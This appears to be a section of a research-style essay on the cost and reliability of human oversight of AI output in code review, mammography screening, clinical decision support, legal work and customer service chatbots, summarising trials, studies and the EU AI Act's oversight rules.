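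AI review has not clearly reduced reviewers' workload. In the survey, people who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume of changes, perhaps because the most overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. Another reason is that the tools seem to attract more work. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), after software projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, people submitted about 8% more changes and bots about 5% more, and the maintainers' total workload rose. With 8% more changes, a tool has to cut the time spent on each one by more than 7% to save the maintainers any time overall.

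How quickly projects accept changes is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects accepted agents' changes faster than human ones on average, although changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. Projects may have accepted the agents' changes faster simply because they were smaller. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

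The same code can also take more or less work to review, depending on what comes with it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that few rejected AI-written changes on principle. The practitioners wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence that somebody had tested it, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. If these are missing, the reviewer has to reconstruct them even when the code is correct, so part of the time a contributor saves by using an agent becomes extra work for the reviewer.

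Tests also miss some faults, as the maintainers in METR's experiment found. Faults that reviewers also miss may stay hidden until a customer or an attacker finds them, so any count of them lags behind the code agents are writing now.

### Reading mammograms

Breast screening shows how far the work of oversight can fall. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram, a breast X-ray. A trial there randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to screening with AI. The software decided whether each examination needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

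In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. In interim results for the first 80,033 women, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.3% (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis). Replacing two readings with one for every woman would have cut it by 50%, so the software must have sent the great majority of examinations to a single radiologist.

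The share of cancers caught depends on two counts:

share caught = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + cancers that surfaced later)

The second count covers cancers that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. With AI, the first count was 6.4 per 1,000 women and the second was 1.55, so the first made up 80.5% of the total. Without AI, the counts were 5.0 and 1.76, and the first made up about 74%.

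Most of the improvement came from the first count. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer surfaced later, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some of them might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so even in this well-specified task, the share of cancers caught is a proxy for what patients want.

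Still, this is the strongest evidence in any of the four sectors that AI can reduce the work of oversight without making it worse. Radiologists check every mammogram for signs of cancer, and biopsies and later diagnoses eventually show whether they were right. Researchers could therefore measure how often radiologists and software together get it wrong. A screening service that knows this error rate can decide to do without the second radiologist for most women.

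AI suggestions can sway the remaining radiologist, who is therefore not a fully independent check. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. In another small study, ten British readers caught a median of 71% of certain cancers on their own, but only 39% when they used software that had missed them. Both experiments included far more AI errors than radiologists would meet in practice, so they show that people defer to AI but not how many cancers they miss as a result in practice.

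### Clinical advice

When AI suggests a diagnosis or a treatment, the doctor has no marked spot to look at. Sánchez hypothesizes that checking such advice takes much the same reasoning as reaching a conclusion independently. This would help explain the results of a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors underestimated GPT-4 and apparently couldn't tell when to follow its advice.

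That result may not apply to every kind of open-ended clinical work. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) mentions a related trial in which GPT-4 did improve doctors' decisions about managing patients' care. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

A larger trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere, saw patients either with or without an AI system that commented on their notes. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the estimate favoured AI, but the difference was not statistically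 significant.

The AI cost about four cents per patient. Testing whether it prevents rare events such as deaths would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients, which the researchers decided was impractical. Advice for that many patients would cost only about $4,000, but following them all up would cost vastly more. The Swedish trial was about as large, but it covered a single disease. Primary care includes fevers, injuries, pregnancies and much else, and an AI system could improve care for one while worsening care for another.

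The clinical officers were not very reliable supervisors either. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious kind of alert, and rated about 92% of its advice as safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. The experts judged that 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

People can also accept bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare*, which covers an earlier period (July to September 2024), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics. The AI's guidance agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, but it included an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8% of cases. The clinicians' final notes contained 67 of these harmful recommendations. A reviewer who only compared the advice with the guidelines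 would have missed most of the harm.

Specialists seem to do better when the mistake is factual. In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found that 6.5% of an AI system's responses contained clinically significant inventions, such as a feature that the patient's heart scan did not explicitly mention. They usually caught these mistakes, and cardiologists and AI together made fewer errors overall. A cardiologist can quickly check an invented finding against the scan report, but poor advice about whether a frail patient should have an operation would not contradict the report.

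### Legal citations and legal strategy

Lawyers use AI mostly to process documents. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT field report, describes tools that search thousands of documents for similar but not identical clauses, and tools that draft documents from common ones. The report is based on more than 20 companies, most of them large and well established. In these cases, the lawyer's job changes from doing the task to reviewing the software's output.

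Lawyers can check some of this work quickly. If the bakery owner's memo cites 20 cases, a program can look them up in a legal database within seconds and can also confirm that the quotations match. But a lawyer has to read each case to find out whether it supports the point it is cited for, which might take 15 minutes per case, or five hours in total.

Invented citations are the best-known failure of AI in law and the easiest to catch. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had not checked the citations properly, but opposing counsel looked up the cases and could not find them.

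Litigants therefore have their work checked for free by an opponent who is highly motivated to find mistakes. This makes counts of invented citations fairly informative about citations, but not about the quality of legal work in general. If the count falls next year, AI may have improved, or firms may have bought software that looks up every case, and neither would show that legal arguments had improved. An opponent also has no reason to point out that a client is pursuing the wrong strategy, and a client who only wants private advice has no opponent to check it.

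An AI system's omissions take more work to find than its false positives. Suppose a system searches 10,000 contracts and flags 300 as containing a risky clause. A lawyer can read the 300 and discard any mistakes, but finding what the system missed means reading contracts it did not flag. If a random sample of 500 unflagged contracts included five with the clause, that would suggest about 97 among all 9,700. Screening services face the same problem with missed cancers, but those are eventually discovered, while a risky clause may go unnoticed until something goes wrong with the contract.

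The strategy is the hardest part to check, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If the bakery owner pays $8,000 to leave her lease, she never learns whether the landlord would have taken $5,000 or whether a court would have let her leave for nothing. A second lawyer could assess the plan, but would charge nearly as much as the first and might reasonably disagree. The right strategy also depends on the owner, who may prefer to pay more to avoid a year of worry.

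### Resolution rates and satisfaction scores

Many customer service queries have clear goals, such as finding a parcel or changing an address. The goal is much less clear when a customer complains and wants an apology or an exception to the rules. Companies judge how well both kinds are handled mainly by the resolution rate, the share of conversations that end without a human taking over, and by the scores customers give afterwards.

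A customer who gives up still counts as a success in a chatbot's resolution rate. Suppose a chatbot closes 700 of 1,000 conversations, a resolution rate of 70%. If 100 of those customers return with the same problem and another 50 give up, the chatbot has solved 550 problems, or 55%. A company that rewards a higher resolution rate might get one by making the button for a human agent harder to find.

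People often give satisfaction scores before they know whether the refund has arrived. The scores can also fail to reflect differences in quality that customers cannot see. In the Kenyan trial, experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better, but median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service conversations in its first month, two thirds of the total. It also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cost, which had lowered quality, and that it was recruiting people again. Klarna kept the assistant. These are Klarna's own statements, so they don't show how much quality fell or why,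 but encouraging scores in the first month were evidently not enough to judge whether the service was good.

Companies can make chatbots easier to check by limiting what they may say. Armstrong and Shah describe a technology company they call Zeta, which uses a language model only to summarise and sort incoming queries. An older kind of program then sends a fixed reply for each category, because the company could not predict exactly what a language model would write. If there were 50 categories, staff would have to approve 50 replies, however many customers wrote in. The remaining risk is that the model puts a query in the wrong category, which staff can test for with a sample of old queries.

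Fixed replies work less well for a customer whose problem fits no category. They may get an accurate answer to a question they didn't ask, unless the system passes the query to a person.

### Who has to answer for the result

The rules about responsibility depend mostly on who could get hurt and who is acting, and very little on how precisely the goal can be stated. For example, the law generally leaves prescribing to licensed professionals, even though calculating a drug dose has an exact answer. Marketing strategy has a very loose goal and needs no licence. Most programmers and customer service staff don't need one either, so responsibility in those sectors falls mainly on the company.

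In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, even though the chatbot had a clear goal, which was to state the airline's own policy. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong AI advice, or for ignoring available information after rejecting correct advice. According to an opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

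*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) uses this idea in an automation score. Four language models rated 2,087 work activities from 0 to 3 for whether AI could do them and from 1 to 5 for the consequences of a failure. An activity that could lead to serious litigation scores at most 0.3, and one that could injure or kill somebody scores zero, however capable the AI is. Like the accountability barrier in the Agent Delegability Index, the risk rating is separate from how well the goal can be specified. When 31 experts rated a sample of the activities, those from law and management gave higher risk ratings than the models did to the activities on which the models disagreed (2.86 compared with 2.51).

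The limits of 0.3 and zero are assumptions, though, and zero is too strict. Sánchez describes a system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes without needing a specialist to confirm each result, although a missed case could cause someone to lose their sight. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease, which met the targets for its review by the US Food and Drug Administration. A precise goal can therefore affect responsibility indirectly, because it lets a regulator test a system in advance, and the maker's evidence can then replace a clinician's check on each patient.

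The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice problems, override their output and stop them. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of the risk of trusting the system too much. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

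The Act originally set this duty to begin in August 2026 for a list of uses that includes hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The classification depends on what people use a system for. Diagnostic software will often count as high-risk, and so will AI that helps judges research and apply the law. A programming assistant, a law firm's drafting tool or an ordinary customer service chatbot usually won't, though companies generally have to tell customers when they are talking to a machine. Among high-risk systems, the oversight duty is the same for a narrow measurement as for an open-ended recommendation, but it is much easier to carry out for the measurement because the overseer can tell when the output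 is wrong. A hospital could appoint a trained overseer with full authority to reject open-ended advice and still get the results seen in Kenya.

Software projects set many of their own rules on who checks code. These rules don't make the checking any quicker, and they can differ completely for similar work. Newman and colleagues note that Debian, which produces a free operating system, requires a person to review every change, while the company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code. In a study that Rahman and colleagues cite, 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub had a policy on AI, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

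### When oversight gets cheaper, and when it gets dearer

In mammography and at Zeta, people moved much of the checking from individual cases to the system as a whole. Whether this saves money depends on how many similar cases there are:

average cost of checking = one-off cost of testing ÷ number of cases + cost of checking each case

Suppose each mammogram is read twice, at $5 per reading, for a total of $10 per woman. A $10 million trial shows that a service can safely cut the number of readings by 44%, which lowers the cost to $5.60. If the cost of the trial is spread over 10 million women, it adds $1 each, for a total of $6.60. If it is spread over one million, it adds $10 each, and the total of $15.60 is more than the original $10.

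Loosely specified work usually has few cases similar enough for a test on some to replace checking the others. A law firm may have handled hundreds of leases, but the bakery owner's dispute also involves her finances, her landlord and her tolerance for risk. A test on other clients' disputes would not show whether the advice suits her, so somebody still has to check her case individually. Capable AI doesn't change this by itself, and it can increase the total amount of checking by producing more work, as happened with the projects that adopted an AI code reviewer.

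Companies may already be choosing AI uses whose results they know how to judge. Armstrong and Shah found that the most mature AI projects usually addressed a problem the organisation had been trying to solve before generative AI arrived, so managers knew what evidence would show that the AI worked. This fits the idea that automation spreads first to tasks with clear goals, even when the technology can attempt tasks with less clear ones. However, the interviews ended in 2025, when companies had only begun to discuss agents.

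How much work a check takes also depends on who does it. Staff at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb use AI to help assemble applications for new medicines from many internal documents. Armstrong and Shah argue that an experienced person can tell whether the text is right, while a novice would have to ask human experts anyway. Likewise, an experienced doctor can check an AI-written consultation note quickly because they know what a proper note looks like. When a goal is loosely specified, the standard exists mainly in experienced people's heads, so a company cannot save money by giving the checking to lower-paid staff.

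Oversight may also become harder over time if the people doing it lose their skills. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when agents help with or take over office tasks. In 17% of them, workers stopped questioning or independently judging what the agent produced. Nearly all the scenarios about fading skills involved an agent that assisted a person rather than replaced them. Because an AI model wrote the scenarios, the percentages don't show how often these problems occur, but 45 workers found a sample of the scenarios plausible.

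Sánchez describes some direct evidence from medicine, a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% during the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the fall doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill.

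Hospitals can test for this by having doctors do some examinations without AI every month and tracking how many adenomas they find. A law firm would struggle to test strategic judgement in the same way, because it has no comparable finding to count. Even if it planted bad advice as a test, the firm would first have to agree on what counts as bad.
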